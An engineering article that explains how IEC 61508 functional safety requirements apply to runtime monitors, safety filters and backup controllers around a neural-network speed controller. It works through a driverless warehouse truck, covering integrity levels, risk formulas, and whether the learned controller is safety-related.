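# Applying IEC 61508 to Runtime Monitors and Backup Controllers in Learning-Based Control

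## IEC 61508, learned controllers and runtime monitors

IEC 61508 is the general international standard for functional safety, which covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that detect danger and act on it. Examples include a refinery's emergency shutdown system and the interlock that stops a press when someone opens its guard. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical technology, first published the standard in 1998. Of its seven parts, Parts 1 to 4 contain the requirements and definitions that a manufacturer must follow to claim compliance, and Parts 5 to 7 contain guidance and examples. Several industries have derived their own standards from it, including IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for road vehicles.

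Until the 1980s, safety logic ran on electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they should be trusted with the job. *Functional Safety*, a Norwegian university course text (Lundteigen, 2026), lists their objections: software was less transparent than wiring, its faults could stay hidden until a particular operating condition triggered them, people could change it too easily, and the industry had no accepted way of developing it. IEC 61508 came out of this debate and provided an accepted way. Controllers that learn their behaviour from data raise all of these objections again, and the methods that answered them for ordinary software work much less well for learned controllers.

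As of early December 2026, the edition in force is still the second, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). Voting on the final draft of IEC's third edition (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and IEC's catalogue still lists it as in development. The 61508 Association, an industry group whose members work on the revision, gives early 2027 as the expected publication date on its *Standards Development* page. That date is only a rough guide, because the same page lists a draft for voting as due in early 2026, although IEC's 2025 draft of Part 4 had already gone out to national committees in February 2025. Anyone starting a project now should work from the 2010 text and check IEC's webstore again before the final assessment. The software part changes a good deal. IEC's summary of the new Part 3 lists clarified requirements on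 formal methods and new ones on regression testing, and the new definitions include software classes for artificial intelligence.

### A driverless truck

One example is a driverless truck that carries pallets around a warehouse where people also work on foot. It travels at up to 6 m/s (about 22 km/h). A learned controller, here a neural network, takes in sensor readings and outputs a speed command many times a second. Its behaviour comes from training data rather than rules written by an engineer. The designers assumed that the brakes would slow the truck at 5 m/s², which would stop it from full speed in 1.2 seconds and 3.6 metres after the brakes take hold.

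The figure of 5 m/s², the sensors' accuracy and the range of situations the truck will meet are all development assumptions, conditions that the designers took for granted. A real truck of this kind would also have to meet ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks.

### Safety functions and integrity levels

Part 4 of the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 defines safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, and risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Functional safety is the part of overall safety that depends on safety systems and other risk reduction measures working correctly. Lundteigen finds this wording vague and substitutes a narrower definition, the safety that active systems achieve in response to hazardous situations. Her definition includes a circuit that senses a pedestrian and applies the brakes, but excludes a steel rail between the truck lane and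 the footpath, because the rail protects people without having to detect anything or move.

The equipment under control is the machine or process that can cause harm, here the truck with its motor, brakes and load. IEC 61508 treats the system that runs the machine from day to day as separate, and a controller that sets the truck's speed would ordinarily belong to that system. Analysts first estimate the risk from the machine and its everyday control system with no safety systems in place. The safety functions and other protective measures must together reduce that risk to a tolerable level.

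Where to draw the boundary of the equipment is partly a matter of judgement. Lundteigen advises against drawing it too narrowly and gives the example of a ship's propeller, which is too small a unit on its own because its interaction with the engine affects the risk. A boundary around only the truck's drive motor would also be too narrow, because it would leave out the load, and a heavy load affects how the truck stops.

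A safety function achieves or maintains a safe state with respect to one specified hazardous event. Its specification covers what the function must do, which comes from the hazard analysis, and how dependably it must do it, which comes from the risk assessment. In an example from the IEC (2022) introductory slides, the hazardous event is the rupture of a pressure vessel, and a valve must open within 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, with a risk reduction of 150. For the truck, the hazardous event is hitting a pedestrian, and the safety function is to stop the truck before it reaches anyone in its path.

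A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act to prevent the hazardous event. If the learned controller slows the truck in time, no demand arises. The frequency of demands affects which measure of reliability is appropriate. For a function that rarely has to act, engineers use the probability that it fails when needed. If a function has to act every day, a failure will soon coincide with a demand, so they use the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The threshold between the two measures is one demand a year. The hourly rate also applies to functions that operate continuously as part of normal running.

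The safety integrity level (SIL) is one of four grades of how reliably a safety function must work, with 4 the strictest. Each grade corresponds to a band of failure figures:

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure on demand | High or continuous demand: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to below 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to below 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to below 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ |
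| 2 | 10⁻³ to below 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to below 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to below 10⁻⁵ |

Lundteigen gives the example of a function with a failure probability of 5 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 band and means that it may fail once in 200 demands. If a demand comes once a year, the function fails to prevent the hazardous event about once in 200 years. The ratio between those two frequencies, 200, is the risk reduction factor, which equals one divided by the failure probability. The IEC slides have a smaller example, in which a risk reduction factor of 80 lowers the fatality rate from one in 10 years to one in 800 years. That is SIL 1, though a caption on the slide mistakenly puts it in the SIL 2 band.

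At the weak end of the hourly range for SIL 2, a function fails dangerously about once in a million hours, or once in 114 years for a single truck running day and night. A fleet of 100 such trucks would have nearly one dangerous failure a year. Each failure leaves one truck unprotected, and someone could be hurt if a demand arrives before anyone notices the failure.

The SIL scale stops at 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour because IEC regards these as the limit of what a single, relatively complex system can currently achieve. The 2025 draft of the third edition kept both limits. Some industries leave out SIL 4 as unrealistic, according to Lundteigen, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

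A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from the sensor through the logic to the brake, so the common phrase "SIL 2 sensor" is imprecise. A single element has a systematic capability, also graded from 1 to 4, which expresses how confident one can be that the element is free of design faults that would defeat its safety function. A controller with systematic capability 2 can be considered for a SIL 2 function, but the function may still fall short of SIL 2 if the brakes are poor or the sensor points the wrong way. IEC lists a clearer separation of the two ideas among the main changes for the third edition.

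### Random and systematic failures

The idea of systematic capability depends on a distinction between two sources of failure. Random hardware failures come from physical degradation, such as a relay contact welding shut or a sensor component giving out. Nobody can predict when a particular part will fail, but a large population of parts fails regularly enough for engineers to estimate a rate. They can then combine the rates of the parts to calculate a figure for the whole function.

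Systematic failures come from mistakes. IEC includes in this class wrong specifications, missing safety requirements, software errors, incorrect maintenance or modification, and electromagnetic interference. A second identical computer protects well against a random failure of the first but provides almost no protection against a programming error, because both computers run the same faulty program and fail together.

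Mistakes also cause a large share of failures. IEC's slides cite a study by the British safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, of 34 incidents involving control systems. The primary cause was in the specification in 44% of cases, in design and implementation in 15%, and in installation and commissioning in 6%, so about two thirds of the failures had causes that were present before the system entered service. Changes after commissioning caused another 20%. The sample is small and comes from chemical plants and machinery, so the exact percentages can't be applied to warehouse trucks. Even so, a standard based only on component failure rates would have missed most of the problem.

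IEC 61508 addresses systematic failures by setting stricter requirements at higher SILs for how people specify, design, code, check and document the system. The 2010 text states that the probability of such failures "cannot in general be quantified", but it allows a manufacturer who has met all the requirements to claim that the safety function achieves its target failure figure. That claim is supported by a calculation only for random failures. For systematic failures, it rests on an agreement among practitioners, drawn from industrial experience, about how much care is enough for a given level of risk. Software doesn't wear out, so its failures are systematic and the claim rests on that agreement alone.

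A wrong output from a learned controller fits neither class neatly. Suppose the truck's network commands 6 m/s towards the mouth of an aisle where someone is crouching beside a pallet. No part has degraded, so this isn't a random hardware failure. The same inputs would produce the same command tomorrow, so the closest class in the standard is systematic failure. But the remedies for systematic failures assume a mistake that somebody can find and correct, and here it is hard to identify one. The training software ran as intended, the network computed what its trained parameters determine, and no document stated the right speed for that scene. An assessor could call this a missing requirement, but the list of missing requirements would then be endless, and retraining the network to handle a crouching person may change its output in scenes it used to get right.

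Hess, Piscol and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety filters as a means for ensuring functional safety in data-driven control* that IEC 61508 defines functional safety with respect to faults, while the automotive standard ISO 21448 also covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the intended function is inadequate.

The errors also look random from outside, because they occur as often as the warehouse produces the scenes that provoke them. Developers usually report an error rate on test data, but this rate is not equivalent to a relay's failure rate in the reliability calculation. Engineers know roughly how a relay's failure rate depends on its surroundings, such as heat and vibration. The network's error rate depends on what the truck encounters, so it can change when the warehouse moves its racks or issues new clothing to the staff, even if the truck stays the same.

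### The safety lifecycle and its demands on a learned controller

IEC 61508 sets out a safety lifecycle of 16 phases. The team first defines the concept and scope, analyses hazards and risks, and sets the safety requirements that follow from the analysis. It allocates those requirements to safety functions, each with its SIL. It then plans operation, validation and installation, writes a detailed safety requirements specification, and builds the safety systems to it. The team installs and validates the systems on site before the operation and maintenance phase, which Lundteigen puts at 10 to 30 years or more for a typical plant. If anything is modified, the team returns to whichever earlier phase the change affects.

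Most of this depends on the specification, because engineers verify the design against it and derive their tests from it. No complete specification exists for the truck's speed control. Hess and colleagues argue that a full list of requirements is impractical for an open environment, meaning one that contains situations nobody anticipated at design time. A warehouse is more predictable than a public road because its operator controls the layout and decides who comes in, but people still run, kneel behind pallets and leave ladders in the aisle.

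Training data take the place of the missing requirements, so the safety argument depends on whether the data are representative and sufficient. Hess and colleagues consider both hard to guarantee. Rare cases at the edge of the intended operating conditions may matter most for safety, and they cost the most to collect. The data also go out of date. A dataset that covered the warehouse well in spring may not cover it in autumn, once a new customer's goods arrive in reflective wrapping, and this drift produces no fault signal.

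Conventional software has incomplete specifications too, as the 44% in the British study suggests, but the gaps are harder to find in a learned controller. A reviewer can read conventional code, follow the logic for a person at the aisle mouth and see that a case is missing. Reviewers can't read a deep neural network this way, and Hess and colleagues count this lack of interpretability among the obstacles to assurance.

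Testing doesn't fill the gap either. For automated driving, Hess and colleagues cite estimates that it would take hundreds of millions of miles to demonstrate the safety that the field commonly requires. There are many kinds of dangerous situations, each so rare that it will probably never occur during a test programme of ordinary length.

### Monitor, switch and backup

Engineers who want the performance of a learned controller can instead make safety depend on other components. A runtime monitor checks the running system against stated conditions and signals when one is violated. A backup controller, simpler than the learned one, can bring the system into a safe state or keep it there. A switch determines which controller's commands reach the motor and brakes.

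In each control cycle, the truck's network outputs a speed command. The monitor uses the truck's present speed and the clear distance ahead to work out whether the truck could follow that command for one more cycle and still stop in time. If it could, the switch passes the command on. If not, the switch hands over to the backup controller, which brakes to a standstill. A bad command therefore takes effect only while there is still room to stop, however often the network outputs one and for whatever reason, provided that the brakes deliver 5 m/s² and the sensors detect the person.

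This arrangement goes back to the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Control engineers wanted to upgrade running systems with better-performing software but could not prove beforehand that it would behave correctly. In Simplex, the new controller ran alongside an older one that was simple and well understood. Decision logic left the new controller in charge as long as the system stayed within the region from which the old one could recover it. Sha set out the general principle in a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, and pointed to the Boeing 777, which paired sophisticated flight control software with a secondary controller based on the control laws of the older 747. In a learning-based system, the neural network takes the place of the new controller.

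Control theorists have since developed related methods called safety filters. A safety filter combines a monitor with an intervention rule to keep the system inside a safe set, a set of harmless states within which the backup controller can keep the system indefinitely if the assumptions are true. Hess and colleagues describe the filter as leaving the everyday controller alone unless intervention is necessary.

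How simple the backup controller can be depends on the machine. For the truck on a level floor, the safe state is standing still, so the backup controller needs to do little more than brake. According to a note in IEC's definition of a safe state, some safe states last only while something continuously controls the equipment. This applies to a drone in the air, so its backup controller must be able to fly it. The truck is closer to the drone's situation on a loading ramp, where its brakes must keep holding after it stops.

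Hess and colleagues found that earlier surveys of safety filters covered algorithms and applications but did not examine how the filters fit into functional safety standards or certification. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and artificial intelligence, recommends supervision functions that keep an AI-based system within defined limits, but they say it doesn't analyse how particular kinds of filter relate to functional safety.

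## Which requirements of the standard a monitor and backup controller can answer

Hess and colleagues try to fill that gap by matching safety filters to two statements they distil from the standards. The first is a requirement to demonstrably reduce risk to an acceptable level. The second is a recommendation to monitor a data-driven controller for departures from the conditions its developers assumed, and to bring the system into a safe condition when one occurs. Neither statement is a clause of IEC 61508, although a monitor with a backup controller seems a natural way to meet both. The requirement summarises that standard's purpose, and the recommendation comes from elsewhere.

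### The risk formula

To show how a filter reduces risk, Hess and colleagues use a formula with four factors:

accepted rate of harm = rate of hazardous behaviour × P(critical event follows) × P(event cannot be controlled) × P(severe harm results)

Each probability is conditional on the step before it. For the truck, the hazardous behaviour could be the learned controller commanding it to pass an aisle mouth too fast. The table shows a worked example with invented figures.

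| Factor | Meaning for the truck | Without a filter | Needed with a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of hazardous behaviour | The network commands too high a speed past an aisle mouth | 0.1 per hour | 0.1 per hour |
| Critical event follows | Someone is in the truck's path | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Event cannot be controlled | Neither the truck nor the person avoids the collision | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| Severe harm results | The collision causes a serious injury | 0.2 | 0.2 |
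| Product | Serious injuries per hour | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |

Without a filter, the truck seriously injures someone about once in 10,000 hours, or once in 14 months if it runs day and night. If the site accepts one such injury in 10 million hours, the risk must fall by a factor of 1,000. The filter doesn't improve the network's commands or keep people out of the aisles, so the whole reduction has to come from the third factor, which means that at most one critical event in 2,000 may end in a collision.

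The formula comes from the automotive standard ISO 21448. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) traces it to an informative annex, where it serves a different purpose. Engineers start from the accepted rate of harm, take the three probabilities from field data, and solve for the tolerable rate of hazardous behaviour, which determines how long they must test.

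*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the rule for stopping such a test. If engineers accept a 5% chance of passing a system that is too dangerous, they need a period without hazardous behaviour equal to about 3 (−ln 0.05) divided by the tolerable rate. Without a filter, the tolerable rate for the truck's network is one hazardous command in 10,000 hours, so the test requires about 30,000 hours of driving without one. With the filter, the tolerable rate rises to one in 10 hours, and the test shortens to about 30 hours.

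Most of that saving depends on the third factor, which engineers still have to justify. They would have to stage about 6,000 encounters without a collision to show by testing alone, at the same 5% level, that no more than one critical event in 2,000 is uncontrollable. Hess and colleagues propose a mathematical proof instead. If it shows that the backup controller can always stop the truck in time, engineers don't have to estimate the third factor by testing.

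### Conditions for bringing the third factor to zero

According to Hess and colleagues, a filter in the optimal case formally reduces the probability of an uncontrollable event to zero. For this, they require the designers to know every disturbance that can occur, every state the system can be in and every available control input, and to have identified the harmful states correctly. The system must also measure its situation accurately, and a certified safe set must exist. In the paper's worked example, a vehicle braking before an obstacle, all of this is known exactly.

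If a spilled liquid on a warehouse floor halves the truck's braking to 2.5 m/s², the distance needed to stop from full speed doubles from 3.6 to 7.2 metres. The proof remains valid for braking at 5 m/s², but it doesn't cover the truck on the wet floor. Hess and colleagues call zero probability an idealisation and accept that in practice a filter can only reduce the probability. Sensor noise, occlusions and disturbances that vary over time keep it above zero. Even the boundary of the safe set usually rests on probabilistic assumptions, because engineers estimate it from noisy data.

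The proof also covers only disturbances within the stated limits. According to Hess and colleagues, anything worse can be excluded as operation outside the intended domain or shown to be rare enough. Either way, the third factor no longer includes the risk of a wet floor, but the risk still exists in the warehouse. Somebody has to keep the floor dry, detect that it is wet, or estimate how often it will be wet.

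The safety proofs depend on conditions about the model and the measurements. IEC 61508 also covers failures of the monitor's equipment and software, such as a computer crash, a programming error or a stuck relay. In the truck example, half of the critical events end in a collision without the filter. To reduce that to one in 2,000, the filter must fail in no more than one critical event in 1,000, counting every cause. That limit includes hardware and software failures, which even a correct proof about braking distances does not address.

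Putze and colleagues found three faults in the formula itself, and all of them matter for a filter.

In the formula, severity depends only on whether the event was controllable, but it may also depend on what led up to the event. Adding a filter can change the share of collisions that cause serious injury. The remaining collisions may be mostly those in which the sensors missed the person entirely and the truck never braked, so that share could be higher than 0.2.

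The formula also covers only one hazardous behaviour, but the same harm usually has several possible causes, and their contributions must be added up. The filter can itself introduce another hazardous behaviour. In ISO 21448's main example, which Betschinske and colleagues work through, an emergency braking system brakes unnecessarily, which can cause a rear-end collision. A truck that brakes hard unnecessarily can throw its load onto someone standing beside it. This risk rises with the number of false interventions, and proving that the truck can always stop does not reduce it.

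Finally, the annex assumes that the conditional probabilities are known from field data, but Putze and colleagues point out that these probabilities depend on the system. An automated car's choice of route, for example, affects how often it follows a lorry. For the truck, figures from manually driven forklifts may be misleading, because the new truck takes different routes and people may step in front of it more readily once they learn that it stops. Each figure in the table would need its own justification.

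### Controllability in the terms of IEC 61508

The third factor relies on controllability, a term from road vehicle safety. Putze and colleagues quote the ISO 26262 definition, which refers to avoiding harm through the "timely reactions of the persons involved" (the driver, passengers or people near the vehicle), possibly with outside support. Hess and colleagues cite the same standard but define controllability as a capability of the system, including its ability to detect critical conditions and move to a safe one. This change makes sense for a machine without a driver, and Putze and colleagues had argued for a similar one in ISO 21448. But it extends the published definition, and an assessor used to ISO 26262 may not accept it without argument.

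For machinery, risk assessment guidance from Leuze, a manufacturer of industrial sensors, lists four parameters of risk: the severity of the injury, people's exposure, the probability that the hazard occurs, and the possibility of preventing or limiting the injury. The last is the nearest counterpart to controllability. For the truck, it would include a pedestrian's chance of jumping clear.

The analyst must not count the filter when setting this parameter, because the required SIL has to follow from the risk without any safety systems. If the analyst rates the hazard as easy to avoid because the truck has a filter, the required SIL falls. If the designers then present the same filter as the safety function that meets the lower SIL, they have counted its protection twice.

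The formula can be put in the standard's own terms without this error. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a specification on machine control systems, lets engineers define the demand rate as the rate of events in which harm would occur if the safety function did not intervene. If every collision injures someone, the truck's demand rate is the product of the first three factors without a filter, 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, or about four demands a year. The monitor may trip far more often, because many interventions will happen when nobody would have been hurt. At four demands a year, the safety function is measured by its hourly failure rate, so engineers cannot read its SIL directly from the one-in-1,000 figure above.

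### Where the monitoring recommendation comes from

Hess and colleagues credit the recommendation to three documents. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, apply to cars and lorries on the road, so neither covers a warehouse truck. The third, TR 5469, published as ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), covers all industries. Its scope includes the truck's situation, in which conventional safety functions protect people from equipment under AI control. But it is a technical report that describes methods and risk factors, so it gives manufacturers advice to follow, not requirements to conform to.

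*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022) summarises the architectures in a late draft of TR 5469. In one, engineers design a safe but less capable backup without AI, and a detector switches to it when conditions become unsafe. The backup can be as simple as a null action. In another, a supervisor restricts the AI to a safe subset of its possible actions. Where neither is available, engineers can use several machine learning components and combine their outputs or put them to a vote. The truck's filter both switches to a backup and limits commands.

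The advice on backups does not apply to every system that contains AI. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread, so that operators better understand the danger. The designers considered the report's options and left out a backup for the AI because an independent emergency shutdown system with conventional logic already performs the safety function. Under IEC 61508, the truck's monitor and backup would have the same role as that shutdown system. They belong in the design because the truck could hit a pedestrian, whether or not TR 5469 recommends them.

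IEC 61508 has its own precedent for the monitor. *Diverse Monitor Techniques in Functional Safety*, a page by the consultancy Risknowlogy, describes a technique in which a separately specified program checks a main controller against simple safety rules, blocks unsafe commands and can force a safe state. Developers write this program in a different language with different tools, and it runs in its own partition of the same computer. It does not have to prove the main controller correct. For a project under IEC 61508, this technique is a firmer starting point than TR 5469, although the project still needs a source for the safety rules and the technique addresses only part of the design.

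The standard's own treatment of AI is less helpful. According to *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), IEC 61508 regards AI as a means of correcting faults and reconfiguring a control system after a fault. This differs from using a neural network to control the machine in normal operation while a monitor supervises it.

IEC's 2025 draft of Part 1 applies the standard directly to class I AI software, which developers can build and review using existing functional safety standards. For class II, it adds the requirements of TS 22440 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence*, 2024), which was a working draft in May 2024. The scope of TS 22440 includes requirements for conventional safety functions that protect systems using AI, so advice that is optional today may become a requirement that an assessor can check.

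The recommendation also calls for monitoring the conditions that the developers assumed, whereas a safety filter checks whether the system is about to leave the safe set. On the wet floor, the truck could be 5 metres from a pedestrian at full speed. The monitor, calculating with 5 m/s², would accept this, although one of its assumptions had already failed. Hess and colleagues acknowledge that a filter similarly does not detect data drift, only that the learned controller's commands would lead out of the safe set. A filter therefore meets the call for intervention well, but the call for monitoring only in part.

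### A claim of conformity

Conforming to IEC 61508 takes more than answering the two statements. Under the conformity clause in the 2025 draft of Part 1, a manufacturer must demonstrate that the system satisfies all relevant requirements to the degree its SIL requires, and so meets the objectives of every clause. A note suggests presenting the demonstration as a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Independent bodies, rather than IEC, provide certification.

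For the software part of the standard alone, a checklist from The 61508 Association (2024) has 45 items to evaluate, including 18 on design and development, four on software safety requirements and four on validation planning. Separate checklists cover management, the safety lifecycle, the system and its elements. A convincing proof that the truck can stop in time would provide evidence for some of these items but be irrelevant to many others.

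The standard allows exemptions for low-complexity systems with dependable field experience if the manufacturer justifies them. A relay that cuts power and applies a spring brake might qualify, but a monitor that interprets laser scanner data on a computer probably would not.

A manufacturer can therefore claim that a filter helps reduce the risk of one hazardous event and follows the advice in TR 5469. To claim conformity with IEC 61508, the manufacturer has to specify the monitor, switch and backup as a safety function, give it a SIL and take it through the lifecycle like any other.

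### The mapping by lifecycle phase

The table follows that route. Its clause numbers come from the 2025 drafts of Part 1 and IEC's Part 3, so a project using the 2010 edition should check them against that edition.

| Phase | What the monitor and backup supply | What must come from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and risk analysis (Part 1, 7.4) | Nothing at the start; in service, records of interventions that may reveal gaps | The hazardous events, the operating domain and the risk without a filter |
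| Allocation (Part 1, 7.6) | A candidate safety function against hitting a pedestrian | The tolerable risk, the SIL and the share of risk reduction left to barriers and other measures |
| Safety requirements specification (Part 1, 7.10; Part 3, 7.2) | An exact condition for intervening, with its assumptions written out | Response time, behaviour at power loss and restart, reaction to faults in the monitor |
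| Architecture (Part 2; Part 3, 7.4.3) | A path to the brakes that overrules the learned controller | Failure rates, tolerance of hardware faults and evidence of independence |
| Software development (Part 3, 7.4) | A small program that engineers can check against a specification | Coding rules, module and integration tests, suitable tools and competent developers |
| Validation (Part 1, 7.14; Part 3, 7.7) | A clear criterion: the truck stops in time whatever the network commands | A validation plan, and measurements of braking and sensing on the real site |
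| Modification (Part 1, 7.16; Part 3, 7.8) | A reason why retraining the network may leave the safety argument intact | An impact analysis of each change, and new evidence when brakes, loads or layout change |
| Functional safety assessment (Part 1, 8) | Proofs, test results and intervention records | A competent, independent assessor and evidence for every other phase |

The filter contributes least to the hazard analysis, and this is also where it depends most on other work. Hess and colleagues state that its guarantee depends on others having already specified and validated the operating domain and a list of hazardous events. The truck's monitor compares speed with clear distance, so it would never reveal that the truck can tip over in a tight turn, crush someone against a loading dock or roll back down a ramp. The 2025 draft also requires analysts to consider malicious and unauthorised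 actions at this stage. For example, a worker might disable the monitor by taping over a scanner to stop nuisance braking, a hazard that analysts could not identify by calculating stopping distance.

The filter helps most with the specification. An engineer given the requirement "stop before reaching a person" still has to decide how far away, at what speed and on what floor. A safe set turns this requirement into a condition that a program can check, and to work it out, the designers must write down the braking force and sensor range they rely on. Hess and colleagues argue that this makes the assumptions easier to understand and the safety argument easier to trace. Requirements that do not fit the model, such as what the truck does when power returns after a failure, have to be written separately.

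The draft of Part 3 has a binding annex on confidence in offline support tools. If engineers compute the safe set beforehand with a numerical program and load the result into the monitor, an error in that program can put the boundary in the wrong place on every truck in the fleet. The monitor would then enforce the wrong boundary even if it works correctly, so the program may need as much scrutiny as the code that runs on the truck.

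Documentation and competence belong to no single phase, and Lundteigen describes them as running across all the other functional safety activities. Those activities continue after delivery. The operator collects failure data, adjusts test intervals and oversees substitute measures while a safety function is out of service. If the truck's monitor is switched off for repair, for example, the site might keep pedestrians out of the aisles or take the truck out of use. A filter gives the people doing this work a definite component to maintain, but someone still has to appoint and train them.

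### Savings that nobody has yet measured

Hess and colleagues expect safety filters to reduce the effort of testing and certification, because a single proof could cover a class of similar situations that engineers would otherwise test one by one. Whether bounding the truck's behaviour covers such classes is, in their words, an "important open requirement", and they call for a quantitative comparison with the established processes.

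Hess and colleagues warn that certifying the safe set can take about as much effort as validating the original control function, depending on the number of variables and the uncertainty of the model. A project could then replace one large task with another and still have to do nearly everything in the right-hand column of the table.

The truck is one of the easier cases because its stopping problem involves little more than distance and speed. Hess and colleagues find that formally verified filters are applicable to systems with few variables and well-structured surroundings. The proof for such a machine may take an afternoon, but measuring how the brakes perform with worn tyres and a full load will take longer. The 30 hours of testing in the earlier calculation do not include these measurements.

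## Deciding whether the learned controller is part of the safety function

IEC 61508 calls a system safety-related if it carries out a safety function, and most of its requirements apply only to such systems. The software requirements in IEC's draft of Part 3 cover programs that form part of a safety-related system or that developers use to build one. Whether they apply to the truck's neural network depends on what the designers use it for. The designers should decide this before they write the safety requirements specification, because taking a network out of the safety function later can require new sensors and wiring.

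### Three arrangements on the truck

In the simplest arrangement, the network drives the truck but is not part of the safety function. The safety function consists of a laser scanner (which measures the clear distance ahead), the conventional monitor, the switch, the backup controller and the brakes. The developer has to show that this chain stops the truck in time whatever speed the network commands, and that the network cannot interfere with the chain. If both are shown, how well the network drives matters mostly for commercial reasons.

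A scanner of this kind can't tell a person from a pallet, so the truck stops for both. To avoid needless stops, a developer might add a camera and a second network trained to recognise people, and have the monitor brake only for them. The stopping rule is still conventional, but the safety function now contains a learned component, because anyone the detector misses has no protection. The developer has to show that the detector will miss people rarely enough in the lighting, clothing and postures found in the warehouse, throughout the truck's time in service.

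The monitor can also be learned. In that case, a single network takes in the camera image and the proposed speed and decides whether to allow the command. It needs all the evidence that a learned detector needs. The developer must also show that it has learned the right relation between speed, distance and braking, which a conventional monitor gets from basic equations of mechanics. Some learned monitors come with a certificate that a separate program can check. Without one, tests are almost the only evidence the developer can offer.

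### Rules for a controller outside the safety function

IEC 61508 allows for an everyday control system that sometimes fails and places demands on the safety function. The developer doesn't have to designate such a system as safety-related if it meets four conditions. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...*, a support page that reproduces an answer IEC published in 2005, summarises them:

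- The developer allows for a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour.
- The developer demonstrates that the control system achieves the rate allowed for.
- The developer determines all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes.
- The control system is separate and independent from every safety-related system.

The answer places these conditions in clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1. That answer predates the 2010 edition, so anyone citing the clause in a safety case should check its number against the current text.

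The figure of 10⁻⁵ per hour limits how much credit the developer can take for the network, and is not a standard that the network has to reach. A developer may claim that the network gives a hazardous command once in 10 hours, but not once in a million hours. The limit is also the upper end of the failure-rate range for SIL 1, so claiming a lower rate would treat the network as a safety function without the work that a SIL requires. *Control systems*, guidance from the British regulator HSE for sites with major chemical hazards, states that a control system is safety-related if the case for tolerable risk relies on a failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour.

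The truck's hypothetical rate of 0.1 hazardous commands per hour is 10,000 times the minimum the developer may claim, so the claim is allowed, but it still needs evidence. Instrumentation Tools' *Process control systems*, a page on an engineers' forum, lists three acceptable kinds: operating experience in a similar application, reliability analysis, and data from industry databases. No database will have an entry for a network trained for one warehouse, and an ordinary reliability analysis covers the computer but not whether the network's commands are safe. That leaves operating experience. Because the claimed rate is so high, the developer needs only about 30 hours of driving without a hazardous command, repeated after each retraining.

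The rule alone does not require a monitor. With the truck's figures, a rate of one hazardous command in 10,000 hours would meet the site's target for injuries, and the standard allows a developer to claim that rate for an ordinary control system. A developer whose truck had driven 30,000 hours without a hazardous command could therefore argue that it needs no safety function against hitting pedestrians, but the evidence would no longer apply once someone retrained the network or rearranged the racks. This makes the argument a poor basis for a product that will change.

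The condition on failure modes is easier to meet than it looks, because the developer can assume that the network may command any speed at any moment. That assumption includes command sequences that are dangerous even when the truck always has room to stop. For example, a network that alternates between full speed and zero several times a second could shake a load off the truck, and a monitor that checks only stopping distance would pass every one of those commands.

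Because each safety function covers one hazardous event, the developer has to decide for each event whether the network is part of the safety function. Suppose the truck tips over if it takes a tight turn at full speed, and only the network's training makes it slow down. The network is then the safety function for tipping, even if the truck has a good monitor for pedestrians. Lundteigen says more generally that control functions fall within functional safety if safety depends on their continuous operation, as in many machines and in railway signalling. Adding a conventional speed limit tied to the steering angle would take the network back out of the safety function for tipping.

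HSE asks designers to define how they achieve independence wherever systems share components, power supplies, accommodation, cable routes or maintenance staff. If the truck's network and monitor run on one computer, the designers have to prevent the network from overwriting the monitor's memory or taking processor time the monitor needs. An annex to IEC's draft of Part 3 describes techniques for preventing both. The independence required depends on the SIL and on failure figures for the whole chain.

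### Artificial intelligence in the 2010 software tables

Table A.2 in Part 3 of the 2010 edition rates software architecture techniques by SIL. It lists "artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2, 3 and 4, and gives no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer can still use a technique that is not recommended, but has to give reasons and agree them with the assessor.

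The entry does not affect a network that only runs the truck, because Part 3 does not apply to that network. It matters a good deal for a learned detector or monitor, and specialists disagree about it. Lundteigen tells students that the 2010 edition does not permit artificial intelligence. Jens Braband of the railway manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the certification company TÜV Rheinland read the entry more narrowly in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*.

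Their argument starts from Part 7's description of the technique, which they quote as clause C.3.9 but also cite as C.3.12. They read it as describing AI that changes a control system after a fault, which they say would make the system unpredictable. They conclude that the description does not cover a network that controls the machine in normal operation.

They accept that a safety system must be predictable, but they think a network can be statistically predictable if developers know how often it errs. Its errors then use up part of the allowance for random failures. In their example, a SIL 1 function may fail in one demand in 10. They give half of that allowance, 0.05, to the hardware and half to a simple learned classifier. They divide the classifier's half again, with 0.025 for wrong classifications and 0.025 for the chance that the training sample gave the developers a misleading estimate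 of the classifier's true error rate.

### How far the argument holds

The narrow reading fits the wording of the entry, which mentions only fault correction. It also agrees with TR 5469, which states that mature functional safety standards do not currently cover AI, though some forbid it outright.

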